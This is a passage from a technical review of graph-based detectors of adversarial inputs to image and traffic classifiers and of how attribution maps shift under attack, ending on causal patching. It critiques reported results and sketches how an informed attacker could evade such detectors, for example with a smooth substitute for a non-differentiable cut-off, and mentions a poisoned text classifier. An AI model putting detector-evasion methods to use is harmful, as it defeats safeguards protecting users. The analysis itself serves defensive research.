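| Detector | AUROC, trained on clean inputs only | AUROC, trained on clean and attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence diagrams | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| LID | 77.6% | 83.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 71.2% | 77.2% |

The evidence about the links themselves is weaker. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, under-optimised links gave a higher AUROC than well-optimised ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But this may simply be because values on links that matter little vary less across clean inputs, which would make any disturbance there stand out more, whether or not it contributes to the error.

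On CIFAR-100, the method detected PGD attacks better than LID did, but neither detected Carlini-Wagner or Boundary attacks well. The substitute selection rule used for this network, which relies only on final weights, may partly explain the method's poor results, but LID also did poorly without using that rule.

An appendix connects the hypothesis to robustness. In a ReLU network without biases, the slope of logit k with respect to input j is a sum over all active paths between them:

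∂f_k/∂x_j = Σ_paths (product of the weights along the path).

Goibert and colleagues argue that pruning leaves fewer paths, which should reduce the slopes and make the network harder to fool. But the paths' contributions can be positive or negative, so pruning can also increase a slope. If two paths contribute 3 and −2.9, the slope is 0.1, and pruning the second path raises it to 3.

They also pruned under-optimised links from a LeNet for MNIST and attacked the result with PGD. Pruning 67% seemed to work best, although they say only that some pruning "might be helpful". The pruning protocol they followed normally includes retraining the network afterwards, so any gain could come from training a smaller network rather than from removing these particular links. Pruning the same number of other links would help separate the two explanations.

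### Relevance graphs and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Nwaigwe and colleagues trained their detectors on attacked images as well as clean ones, using about 14,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. Each detector was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that used one summary of the relevance graph: node degree, node importance or the relevance of the outermost links, those between the last two layers. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that each one caught:

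| Network and attack | Node degree | Node importance | Outermost-link relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, FGSM | 99.86 | 100 | 99.72 |
| VGG19, DeepFool | 99.08 | 99.35 | 96.82 |
| VGG19, Carlini-Wagner | 4.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| MobileNet, Carlini-Wagner | 90.74 | 99.43 | 90.06 |
| InceptionResNetV2, Carlini-Wagner | 94.31 | 88.13 | 78.76 |

All three detectors caught nearly all FGSM attacks on VGG19 and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean photographs. They missed almost all Carlini-Wagner attacks on the same network. They caught most Carlini-Wagner attacks on MobileNet and InceptionResNetV2, but also wrongly flagged 15 to 36% of clean photographs.

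Node degree contains more information about the VGG19 attacks than the logistic regression captured. Nwaigwe and colleagues also built a test that compares an input with clean and attacked training images that received the same label. For each node, the test averages the distance between the input's degree and the degrees in each group. It then sums these averages over a set of nodes and divides the clean total by the attacked total.

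Suppose a node has degrees of 4 and 6 for two clean images and 0 and 2 for two attacked ones. An input with a degree of 5 is on average 1 away from the clean images and 4 away from the attacked ones, so the ratio of the first distance to the second is 0.25. An input with a degree of 1 has a ratio of 4, and a high ratio indicates an attack.

One version of the test uses only nodes whose average degree falls under attack in every class. For Carlini-Wagner on VGG19, 34 of about 5,100 nodes qualified, compared with 776 for PGD, and the AUROC was 74.83%. The other version, which chooses nodes separately for each predicted class, reached 97.36%. The attack apparently changes the graph in different ways for different classes, which a single linear rule could easily miss.

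Nwaigwe and colleagues link the weaker results to the strength of the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks. Strength cannot be the whole reason, because DeepFool lowered the average degree of 925 VGG19 nodes in every class, and all three logistic regressions detected it. Failed attacks could also have contributed, because they may leave a photograph almost unchanged, and the sample sizes suggest that the detectors had to classify all 10,000 attacked images, including any that did not fool the network. This explanation would be hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 97.36%, though, if both tests used the same images.

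The class-specific test isn't reliable everywhere either. On a small fully connected network for MNIST, its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 39.65%, which is worse than guessing.

Comparisons with older detectors are hard to generalize from one paper to another. Nwaigwe and colleagues found that LID's accuracy averaged around 50%, no better than chance, whereas Goibert and colleagues obtained a respectable AUROC with it. Goibert and colleagues also found that the original tests of the Mahalanobis detector had applied the stated ε at every step of PGD, which made the total change much larger than ε and easier to detect.

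### NeuroTrace

In April 2026, Ben Hmida and Khan tested provenance graphs against six attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. Three were white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR). The other three were black-box attacks: Square, SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs, and SIT, which aims to produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks. For each attack, they trained a graph neural network on 800 clean and 800 attacked images and tested it on 200 of each. In a transfer test, they trained a detector on white-box attacks and tried it on black-box ones, then did the reverse.

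They also compared NeuroTrace with CIGA, the LRP-based detector of Zhang and colleagues (2024). The table gives accuracy for the first two tests and detection rates for the comparison, all in percent:

| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Transfer test | NeuroTrace in the comparison | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75 | 100 | 99.75 | 99.49 |
| PGD | 97.75 | 96.67 | 99.75 | 90.09 |
| APGD-DLR | 97.50 | 100 | 99.75 | 90.01 |
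| Square | 98.00 | 98.33 | 98.61 | 94.16 |
| SPSA | 98.50 | 98.33 | 98.89 | 93.56 |
| SIT | 99.00 | 98.33 | 98.33 | 95.62 |

The detector was 96.75% accurate on FGSM, missing 5 attacks and raising 8 false alarms in 400 photographs. That is a false alarm on 4% of clean photographs, which is too many wherever attacks are rare. A single detector trained on all six attacks did better, with at least 99.75% accuracy on each. As Ben Hmida and Khan point out, this result doesn't show how well it would detect a new attack.

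The transfer test addresses that question more directly, but it was probably very small. Every accuracy it reports is consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked photographs, since 96.67% is 58 out of 60 and 98.33% is 59 out of 60. A detector that catches all 30 attacks could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

The size of the perturbations is a more serious problem. The limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 (about 0.03) used in most work on CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida and Khan describe this as a stress test, but larger changes are usually easier to detect. Gebhart's accuracy rose with the distortion. When Qiu and colleagues tested an attack that pastes a conspicuous patch onto the picture, their AUROC rose from 80% for the smallest patch to 90% for the largest.

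Large perturbations could also explain the successful transfer. Attacks that alter a photograph heavily may disturb the network in similar ways because they add so much noise, regardless of how they produce the wrong label. Ben Hmida and Khan suggest instead that adversarial inputs share a deeper change in how information flows through the network. Testing the detector on photographs with random noise of the same size would help decide between these explanations. If it flagged noisy photographs that the network still classified correctly, it would be responding to the noise. Qiu and colleagues' detector flagged 93.85% of randomly generated images on their digit network, which gives some reason to suspect this.

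The comparison with CIGA gives NeuroTrace an advantage unrelated to the graphs, because CIGA learns only from clean inputs while NeuroTrace's detectors also train on attacked ones. In Goibert and colleagues' experiment, training on attacked inputs raised the AUROC of the two older detectors by about six points. NeuroTrace leads CIGA by less than six points on four of the six attacks, and by almost ten on PGD and APGD-DLR. It is also unclear which NeuroTrace detector was used in the comparison. The figures for FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR match the detector trained on all six attacks, but those for Square and SPSA match none of the paper's other results.

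Ben Hmida and Khan also tested two attacks on malware detectors and reported an accuracy and AUROC of 100% for both. The same table lists a detection rate of 0% at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is impossible if the AUROC is 100%. They attribute the 0% rate to the metric failing when the scores separate perfectly.

The reported extraction times also conflict for one of the malware detectors, as they do for photographs. The time per input is 5 to 10 milliseconds in the text but 24.64 seconds in the table. At the 16 to 21 seconds measured for a photograph, extracting the 2,000 graphs for one attack one after another would take 9 to 12 hours, which may be why the test sets are small.

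### How much the detectors need the graph

Ben Hmida and Khan left open how much the links contribute. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this question in *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks’ behavior* by testing each type of node information separately. Their graphs covered only the final, fully connected layers of the target model, a classifier of breast tissue images. A graph neural network with all the node features reached an accuracy of 92.19% on a mixture of FGSM, PGD and the closely related BIM. With only the most useful feature, it still reached 91.31%.

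The least useful feature depends on how many of a unit's inputs are zero, so it is the same for every unit in a layer, and in this classifier it was informative for only one layer. Unless the links also differed between inputs, a detector using this feature alone had just one informative number per image, yet it was right 85.31% of the time on FGSM and PGD images. LID scored below 70% on the same images.

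Goibert and colleagues also found that counting the points in a persistence diagram detected adversarial inputs as well as using the whole diagram in their two simplest settings, though not on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Graph detectors may therefore succeed partly because of a general change in how many units are active, and measuring that change doesn't require a graph.

### From a difference to a mechanism

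A successful attack changes which logit is largest, so a graph that includes the last layers has to change as well. It is fairer to compare an attacked image of a cat that the network labels "dog" with clean images of dogs. But even these graphs should differ, because the attacked image still shows a cat. Qiu and colleagues use this difference when they trace back from the runner-up class. Their detector relies partly on the remaining evidence for the true class, which helps expose the attack but doesn't explain how the attack overcame that evidence.

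To show that a difference is specific to the attack's effect, researchers would also need other comparisons, such as with failed attacks, which alter the input deliberately but leave the label correct, or with ordinary photographs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Goibert and colleagues used only successful attacks. They do illustrate that adversarial noise changes persistence diagrams while random noise barely does, but they use points arranged in a circle, not a network's activations.

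An attack may also succeed without producing the expected pattern. On VGG19, outermost-link relevance revealed 99.72% of FGSM attacks but none of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. If the Carlini-Wagner images did fool the network, it can misclassify an image without the pattern that revealed the FGSM attacks. That pattern may be a side effect of FGSM changing every pixel by a similar amount.

Ben Hmida and Khan propose that an attack causes a "systemic tainting" of the network's computation, in which a small change spreads through many layers and alters the whole graph. Their results are compatible with this. But any change to the input can spread this way, even a harmless one such as slightly higher brightness, so the spread alone cannot explain the network's error.

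An experimenter could test the idea by restoring the suspicious part of the graph to its clean values during an attacked run and checking whether this brings back the correct label more often than restoring a random part of the same size. Nwaigwe and colleagues suggested a related experiment, removing the nodes that their statistical test relies on, but did not run it. The repair method in *DeepProv* alters activations, so it comes closer to a causal test.

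### Thresholds and informed attackers

Gebhart notes that earlier detectors often failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The same paper adds, without a test, that its authors cannot envision a white-box attack that would seriously weaken their method. Nwaigwe and colleagues argue, also without a test, that an adaptive attack on their method would be very difficult to design because their graphs keep only the top 1% of links, and this cut-off is not differentiable.

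The cut-off does block the most obvious approach. A link is either in the graph or not, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves every link where it was. The slope of a node's degree is then zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. But an attacker can use a smooth substitute when calculating slopes. For a link with relevance R and a cut-off at t, one such substitute is

s(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − t)/w)),

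where w sets how gradual the transition is. With R = 0.9, t = 1 and w = 0.1, s is about 0.27 and its slope is about 2. The positive slope indicates that raising the relevance would bring the link into the graph. The detector itself keeps its sharp cut-off, and the attacker only needs the substitute to find a promising direction.

Black-box attacks don't need gradients, so a random search like Square's could look for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector. A slow detector would make this search take a long time, since 5,000 graphs at 16 seconds each take about 22 hours, but running time is a different obstacle from the one Nwaigwe and colleagues describe.

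An attacker could also ignore the graph and imitate a clean input's activations. For the three large networks, the graphs of Nwaigwe and colleagues cover only the last three layers and depend only on the trained weights and the activations entering those layers. If an altered picture of a cat produced the same activations at that point as a clean picture of a dog, it would receive the dog's label and graph. The attacker could use gradients to reduce the distance between the two sets of activations, without having to deal with the cut-off. Only an experiment can show whether an attacker could get close enough within a small ε.

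Nwaigwe and colleagues also say that the cut-off rules out gradient masking. Gradient masking normally means that a defence hides useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness, and a non-differentiable step is a typical way to do that. Goibert and colleagues argue that their own detector does not depend on gradient masking, because it also caught the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients. However, Boundary targeted only the classifier, so catching it is poor evidence of how hard the detector is to evade. Ben Hmida and Khan make no such claim for NeuroTrace, and call joint attacks on the classifier and detector a crucial next step.

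## How attributions change when the input is attacked

Attribution scores, like activation graphs, usually change when an attack alters the input. If the attack also changes the prediction, say from "cat" to "ship", a faithful attribution should change because it explains a different output. If the prediction stays the same but the scores change, either the attribution method is unstable or the network now reaches the same answer in a different way.

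### Splitting a changed prediction among the pixels

With the clean input x as the baseline, integrated gradients give each pixel of the attacked input x + δ the score

score_i = δ_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x + tδ) dt,

and the scores add up to f(x + δ) − f(x), the whole change in the logit. A pixel that the attack left alone scores 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using attacked images as baselines. If someone alters a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero and then uses it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant, traces of the alteration end up in the explanation. This is a problem when the aim is to explain the elephant rather than the alteration. However, the method requires the clean input, which is available to a researcher who made the attack but usually not to somebody who receives a suspicious photograph.

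Even when the clean input is available for comparison, an attribution map that highlights a few pixels may misdescribe the cause of the change, because an attack can spread its effect over many pixels. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, moving every input by ε = 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 of this. If all the weights are the same size, the ten highest-scoring pixels account for 1% of the change. If ten weights were ten times the average, with the overall average unchanged, those ten pixels would still account for only 10%.

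Comparing ordinary maps before and after the attack doesn't help much here either. Suppose a linear model has 490 weights of 0.01 and 510 of −0.01, every pixel has the value 0.5, and the sign of the output decides the label. The attack moves the output from −0.1 to 0.2, which flips the label. Gradient times input gives each pixel a score of 0.005 or −0.005 before the attack, and 0.0053 or −0.0047 after it. These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.998, and the plain gradient doesn't change at all. Both maps are correct, so a nearly unchanged map does not prove that the method missed something.

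The comparison also has to explain the same output before and after the attack. If the user explains whichever class the model predicts, and the score for the other class is −f, an attack that changes the prediction flips every sign. The similarity then becomes −0.998, although the attributions for f have barely changed.

Each pixel contributes independently to the output of a linear model, but in a nonlinear model part of a change in output can come from interactions between pixels. For f = x₁ · x₂, raising both inputs from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21. Raising either input alone would add 0.1, so the remaining 0.01 comes from raising both together. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) shows that, under a simplifying assumption, these joint effects sum over all pairs of pixels to δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the input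 and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This sum counts each pair in both orders, so it is 0.02 in the example. Integrated gradients split the joint effect equally here and give each input 0.105.

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scores image regions by their importance to the attack. The method divides the image into a grid, repeats the attack while allowing changes to only some regions, and records the size of the perturbation required each time. A region's score is its Shapley value, computed from these perturbation sizes. This could identify a region that makes the network easy to attack, but it requires many new attacks, and it does not divide the effect of the one perturbation an investigator has found among the regions.

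### Attributions of attacked network traffic

There is some reason to expect scores to follow the prediction. For a model with a single unit, f(x) = q(w · x), the integrated gradients with baseline x′ are

score_i = [f(x) − f(x′)] · w_i (x_i − x′_i) / [w · (x − x′)].

Each input's score is the change in the output multiplied by that input's share of the change in the sum. An attack that changes f(x) therefore rescales every score. *PASA* (2024) starts from this formula and proposes using the sensitivity of integrated gradients to detect adversarial inputs.

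Measurements on larger networks are harder to read. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, attacked a neural network that flags malicious internet traffic. They used FGSM and then repaired the altered records so that they obeyed certain rules, for instance that a maximum cannot be smaller than a mean. The table gives the cosine similarity between the scores for the original and the repaired records, averaged over four datasets. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input.)

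| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.038 |
| LIME | 0.043 | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.706 | 0.316 | −0.025 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline near the decision boundary | 0.827 | 0.480 | 0.181 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.204 | −0.069 | −0.025 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline near the decision boundary | 0.810 | 0.516 | 0.266 |

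At ε = 0.1, the repaired attack fooled the network on 51.5% of the records it had classified correctly. The averages combine these records, whose scores should have changed, with the rest, whose scores perhaps should not have. LIME's low similarity at ε = 0.01 probably has little to do with the attack, because the similarity rises as the attack gets stronger. LIME uses random samples, and on two of the datasets its top features often differed between repeated runs on the same input.

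El-Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether the highest scores fell on features that the attack had changed. On average, the attack had changed 20% of LIME's top three features and none of SHAP's. With a version of LIME that samples only rule-abiding records, the share rose to 38.4%. FGSM normally changes every feature with a non-zero slope, so these figures depend on which changes were counted, which the paper does not specify. Low overlap is unsurprising, because these methods explain the output relative to a baseline or a set of reference records, not the clean input, and a feature can strongly affect the output without having changed.

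### Why scores can move while the prediction stays

For a smooth function, a small change δ has these approximate effects:

change in the output ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

change in the gradient ≈ Hδ,

where g is the gradient at the original input. To keep the output constant, δ only has to make the first expression zero. With thousands of pixels, that leaves a great many directions in which to move, and in some of them Hδ may be large.

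For example, let f = x₁ + 20x₂². At (0, 0) the output is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ appears to matter. At (−0.05, 0.05) the output is still 0, because −0.05 and 20 × 0.0025 cancel, but the gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ appears twice as important as x₁. The Hessian H has a single non-zero entry, 40, and multiplying it by the 0.05 change in x₂ gives the gradient's new second component, 2.

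A ReLU network has no curvature within each of its linear regions, so H is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no change. Instead, the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. In the earlier test function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0.99 to 1 as x goes from 0.99 to 1.01, while the slope drops from 1 to 0:

| Quantity | x = 0.99 | x = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.99 | 1 |
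| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.99 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Integrated gradients change little at the jump because they average the slope along the whole line from the baseline to the input. This protection is only partial in a deep network, because a small change in the input can shift the entire line across many such boundaries.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to attack explanations while keeping the predicted label unchanged. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly. Changing pixel values by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale moved the high scores to parts of the picture that a person would not consider important. In one case the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but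 the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to manipulate. Even after random noise of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000.

The paper explains this partly by the number of inputs. For the single-unit model q(w · x), a perturbation changes every gradient score by the same proportion,

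(w · δ) · q″/q′,

where q′ and q″ are the first and second derivatives of q. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum can grow with the number of inputs even if the L2 norm of the weights stays fixed, much as 1,000 tiny contributions added up to 0.3 in the linear model. But a change in equal proportion leaves the ranking of the pixels intact, and it vanishes once the scores are normalised, as they were in the experiments. A single unit therefore cannot account for the moved maps. For that, a network needs several units with different weights, so that the perturbation can change how much each one counts.

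In the single-unit model, the direction of input change that most alters the prediction also most alters the scores. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that these two directions can differ in a two-layer network, and found that they were roughly perpendicular for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. This is consistent with attacks that change the attribution map without changing the predicted label, although even two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

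### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made one picture's attribution map resemble another's. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like that of a cat. They did this for 100 ImageNet photographs with each of six methods on VGG-16: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. They obtained comparable results on ResNet-18 and two other networks.

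LRP is on the list even though it was applied in most layers with the α = 1, β = 0 rule, whose maps barely depend on the later layers of the network. That insensitivity evidently doesn't make a map hard to manipulate, because the relevances still depend on the activations, which change with the input.

Their geometric account starts from the set of all inputs with exactly the same output. This set forms a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it everywhere. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged but can turn the gradient. For a smooth network they proved that

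change in the gradient's direction ≤ |λ_max| · d,

where λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby and d is the distance travelled along it. On a circular contour with a radius of 0.1, the curvature is 10, and a walk of length 0.1 turns the gradient by about 57 degrees. On a circle with a radius of 10, the same walk turns it by about half a degree. The distance along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so two pictures that look the same may be far apart in this sense.

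The proposed remedy reduces the curvature by computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network. The copy replaces ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz)) / β, which has a rounded bend instead of a kink. (This β is unrelated to the one in LRP.) With β = 10, the test function's slope changes from 1 to 0.525 at x = 0.99 and from 0 to 0.475 at x = 1.01. The bound shrinks in proportion to β, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that values around 1 worked well. Smoothing approximately restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also less effective. SmoothGrad was similarly robust but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

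The drawback of smoothing is that the scores describe the smoothed copy rather than the original function. At x = 2 the test function is flat, but with β = 1 its smoothed copy has a slope of 0.27. For a single ReLU unit, smoothing is provably equivalent to averaging the gradient over random noise around the input. A smoothed score is therefore better understood as a summary of the neighbourhood around an input than as an explanation of that exact input.

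### Separating the method's weakness from the network's

Ghorbani and colleagues argued that the large difference between the original and altered maps comes from the network, not from a fault in the attribution method, because the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both inputs. The function x₁ + 20x₂² supports this view. At (0, 0) neither input contributes anything, while at (−0.05, 0.05) the two contributions cancel. The output is the same at both points but the contributions behind it differ, so a method that gave both points the same scores would be wrong.

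In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this point to criticize how researchers compare attribution methods. The usual tests count two inputs as similar if they look alike or are numerically close. A poorly trained network may respond to them very differently, and the attribution method then scores badly because of the network's weakness. For example, when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added to an image, the network misclassified about half of the resulting pictures. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

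Their definition adds a condition on the output. An input x̃ counts as similar to x if

|f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ η and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where f is the logit of the class predicted for x, and η and ρ are limits that the user sets. Their robustness measure is the average L2 distance between the scores for x and for such inputs. To produce the inputs, they train a small image generator separately for each picture.

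The comparison used a well-trained and a deliberately under-trained network for each of three datasets. Their accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. Under an older sensitivity measure, integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the under-trained one, and guided backpropagation fell from third to last between the two X-ray networks. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order on both networks for all three datasets.

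That is a desirable property, but differences in the size of the scores could explain it. The measure, as defined, does not adjust for size, so halving all of a method's scores would halve its distance and improve its rank without making its maps more stable. Some methods produce larger scores than others, which could fix the order whatever the network. The condition on the output is also loose in practice. In the examples, the logit can differ by up to 5. Integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the baseline, so their total can legitimately differ by up to 5 as well.

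The earlier attacks are still a problem under the new definition. The photographs that Dombrowski and colleagues altered produced almost exactly the same outputs as the originals, so they would count as similar inputs for any reasonable ρ. The main change Kiourti and colleagues make is to average over many inputs instead of looking for the worst one. An average is useful for choosing a method for everyday use, but someone who expects an attacker needs to know the worst case.

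Other results suggest that the effects of the network and the attribution method on instability can't be fully separated. In the intrusion study, switching DeepLIFT's baseline from zero to a training record near the decision boundary raised the similarity at ε = 0.1 from −0.069 to 0.516. The network was unchanged, so it was not the only cause of the instability. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) instead tested the same method on different networks. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a sensitivity of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but was as stable as Grad-CAM on another transformer. A few extreme images dominate these averages, so the exact ratio means little.

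A change in attributions is sometimes the most useful sign available that a model has been attacked. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports an experiment in which an attacker planted a rare cue in the training messages of a text classifier, which alters the network instead of a single input. As the share of planted messages grew, the attack's success rate rose to 88%, while accuracy on ordinary messages improved. The attributions drifted towards the planted cue, and the drift correlated with the attack's success (r = 0.79), so a perfectly stable explanation would have hidden the attack.

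Stability is a poor goal by itself, because a map that never changed would score perfectly. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the attribution scores predicted the drop in the logit. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method was on average about 90 times more stable than the next best under attacks on ImageNet explanations. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful to the model.

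### Measuring how far a map has moved

Many of these studies count how many of the k highest-scoring pixels stay in the top k after an attack. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), object that this measure treats a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. If the top pixels are 1, 3 and 5 of a row before an attack and 2, 4 and 6 after it, the overlap is zero, though a person would see the same map.

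They also count a pixel as a match if it is next to one of the original top pixels. For integrated gradients on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the overlap after an attack was near 40% by the old measure and above 90% by the new one. In a survey, 70.37% of the answers agreed better with a neighbourhood measure than with plain overlap. (The percentages fit 19 answers out of 27, so the survey may have been small.)

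The old measure seems to overstate fragility, but the new one can easily understate it. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and the test used the top 100, whose 3 by 3 neighbourhoods can cover most of the picture. If both sets of 100 pixels were scattered at random, the expected match would be about 70%, compared with 13% for plain overlap. Real maps are more clustered, which lowers the expected match between unrelated maps, but a 90% match is still weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

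The choice of measure also matters outside images. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that as small changes to the input grew, the cosine similarity of explanations for three intrusion detectors declined only moderately, even though the set of top five features changed. Cosine similarity can stay high when one or two scores dominate, even if the order of the remaining features changes.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, makes attributions more stable. It did on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet the benefit mostly disappeared, as the following results for ResNet-50 under random noise show:

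| Method | Plain overlap, normal training | Plain overlap, adversarial training | With neighbours, normal training | With neighbours, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38.3% | 17.3% | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 19.5% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 29.1% | 55.7% | 76.4% | 97.5% |

The neighbourhoods here are 7 by 7 pixels. Plain overlap fell for two methods and nearly doubled for DeepLIFT. The perturbation was random noise, so the table doesn't show how the same networks would respond to a deliberate attack on their explanations.

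A theoretical result may help explain why the evidence is mixed. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial training with an L-infinity limit acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum, multiplied by ε, is the 0.3 from the linear example, so the training penalizes this build-up of small contributions. Such penalties also push many slopes towards zero, which gives cleaner maps. But the penalty applies to the slopes, not directly to the curvature. If training shrinks all slopes tenfold, a change from (1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1) becomes one from (0.1, 0.09) to (0.09, 0.1). The two gradients are ten times closer together, but the ranking still flips.

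### Drift in security and audio classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied SHAP scores for classifiers of phishing pages and network traffic. Two of the classifiers were a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds them. Neither has useful gradients, because the output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. XGBoost's accuracy on the phishing data therefore barely fell under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input. It averaged 98.0% across all attack strengths, compared with 98.1% without an attack. The Square attack lowered the average to 36.2%, so the model wasn't robust.

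The striking claim is that the failed ZOO attack still caused large shifts in XGBoost's explanations. The evidence is an index that compares the average drift D of the scores at each attack strength with the drift at the greatest strength:

index = 1 − average of D(ε) / D(ε_max).

The index was 0.111 for XGBoost and 0.287 for the random forest, where lower supposedly means less stable. But doubling all the drifts leaves the index unchanged. It is 0.5 if drift grows steadily with ε and close to 0 if drift reaches its maximum at once, however small that maximum is. The lowest possible value with the study's ten attack strengths is about 0.056 if drift never decreases. XGBoost had that value on one traffic dataset, so the weakest attack must have moved the scores about as much as the strongest did. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index captures only the shape of the drift curve, but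 they still read a low value as substantial drift.

The paper's maps of drift for individual features do show higher values for XGBoost, but XGBoost's SHAP scores are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. When a prediction goes from 98% to 99%, the probability rises by 0.01 and the log-odds by about 0.7. The label stays the same, but XGBoost's scores have to account for the 0.7. Some of the drift may therefore correctly reflect changes in the model's output that don't affect its accuracy.

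The same goes for their finding that, in a small neural network, the features with the steepest slopes also had the largest drift in their scores. They take this to mean that explanations are least trustworthy for the features an attacker would target. But in a linear model, moving a feature by ε changes its SHAP score by exactly the weight times ε, so the steepest features drift most even when every score is right.

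Audio classifiers provide a cleaner test, because the attack had to leave the prediction unchanged. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) tested three networks that detect AI-generated music on 100 recordings, adding noise designed to be inaudible and to change the Grad-CAM and LRP maps. On average, the maps became more diffuse and lost much of their original structure. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to manipulate than classical and acoustic recordings with frequent silences, probably because it has more sound to mask the noise.

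The paper ranks nine combinations of network and attack by how easily the explanation changed. The transformer AST was the most vulnerable, with a mean rank of 3.00, followed by the convolutional VGGish at 4.17. SpecTTTra, a transformer built for long recordings, was the most resistant at 7.83. The score multiplies the shift in the map by the sound quality of the altered recording, so a network can look resistant partly because the noise needed to shift its maps is easier to hear. Under the inaudible-noise attack, SpecTTTra's altered recordings had the lowest sound quality of the three networks by most measures. The paper reports these ranks and averaged maps but not how far the scores themselves moved. It also doesn't compare the attacks with random noise of equal loudness. In the ImageNet experiments, random noise alone had displaced most of the top pixels.

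## Testing attributions against causal interventions

A unit's attribution score can stay stable under attack even if the unit did not contribute to the wrong answer. An experimenter can test whether it did by changing the unit's activation during a run and measuring how the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and the recovered fraction

Let M(x) be an output of the network for the input x, such as a logit. M(x | a ← v) is the same output when the experimenter sets unit a to the value v and the later layers recompute their activations. The effect of ablating the unit is

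M(x | a ← 0) − M(x).

Some experimenters use the unit's average activation instead of 0. Patching takes the new value from a second run. For an attacked image and its clean original, the effect is

M(attacked | a ← a(clean)) − M(attacked),

where a(clean) is the unit's activation in the clean run. The opposite direction, from the attacked run into the clean one, is also common. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use that direction for pairs of prompts. They average the effect over many pairs and then take the absolute value of that average.

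To compare effects between images, an experimenter can divide by the whole change that the attack made:

recovered fraction = (patched − attacked) / (clean − attacked).

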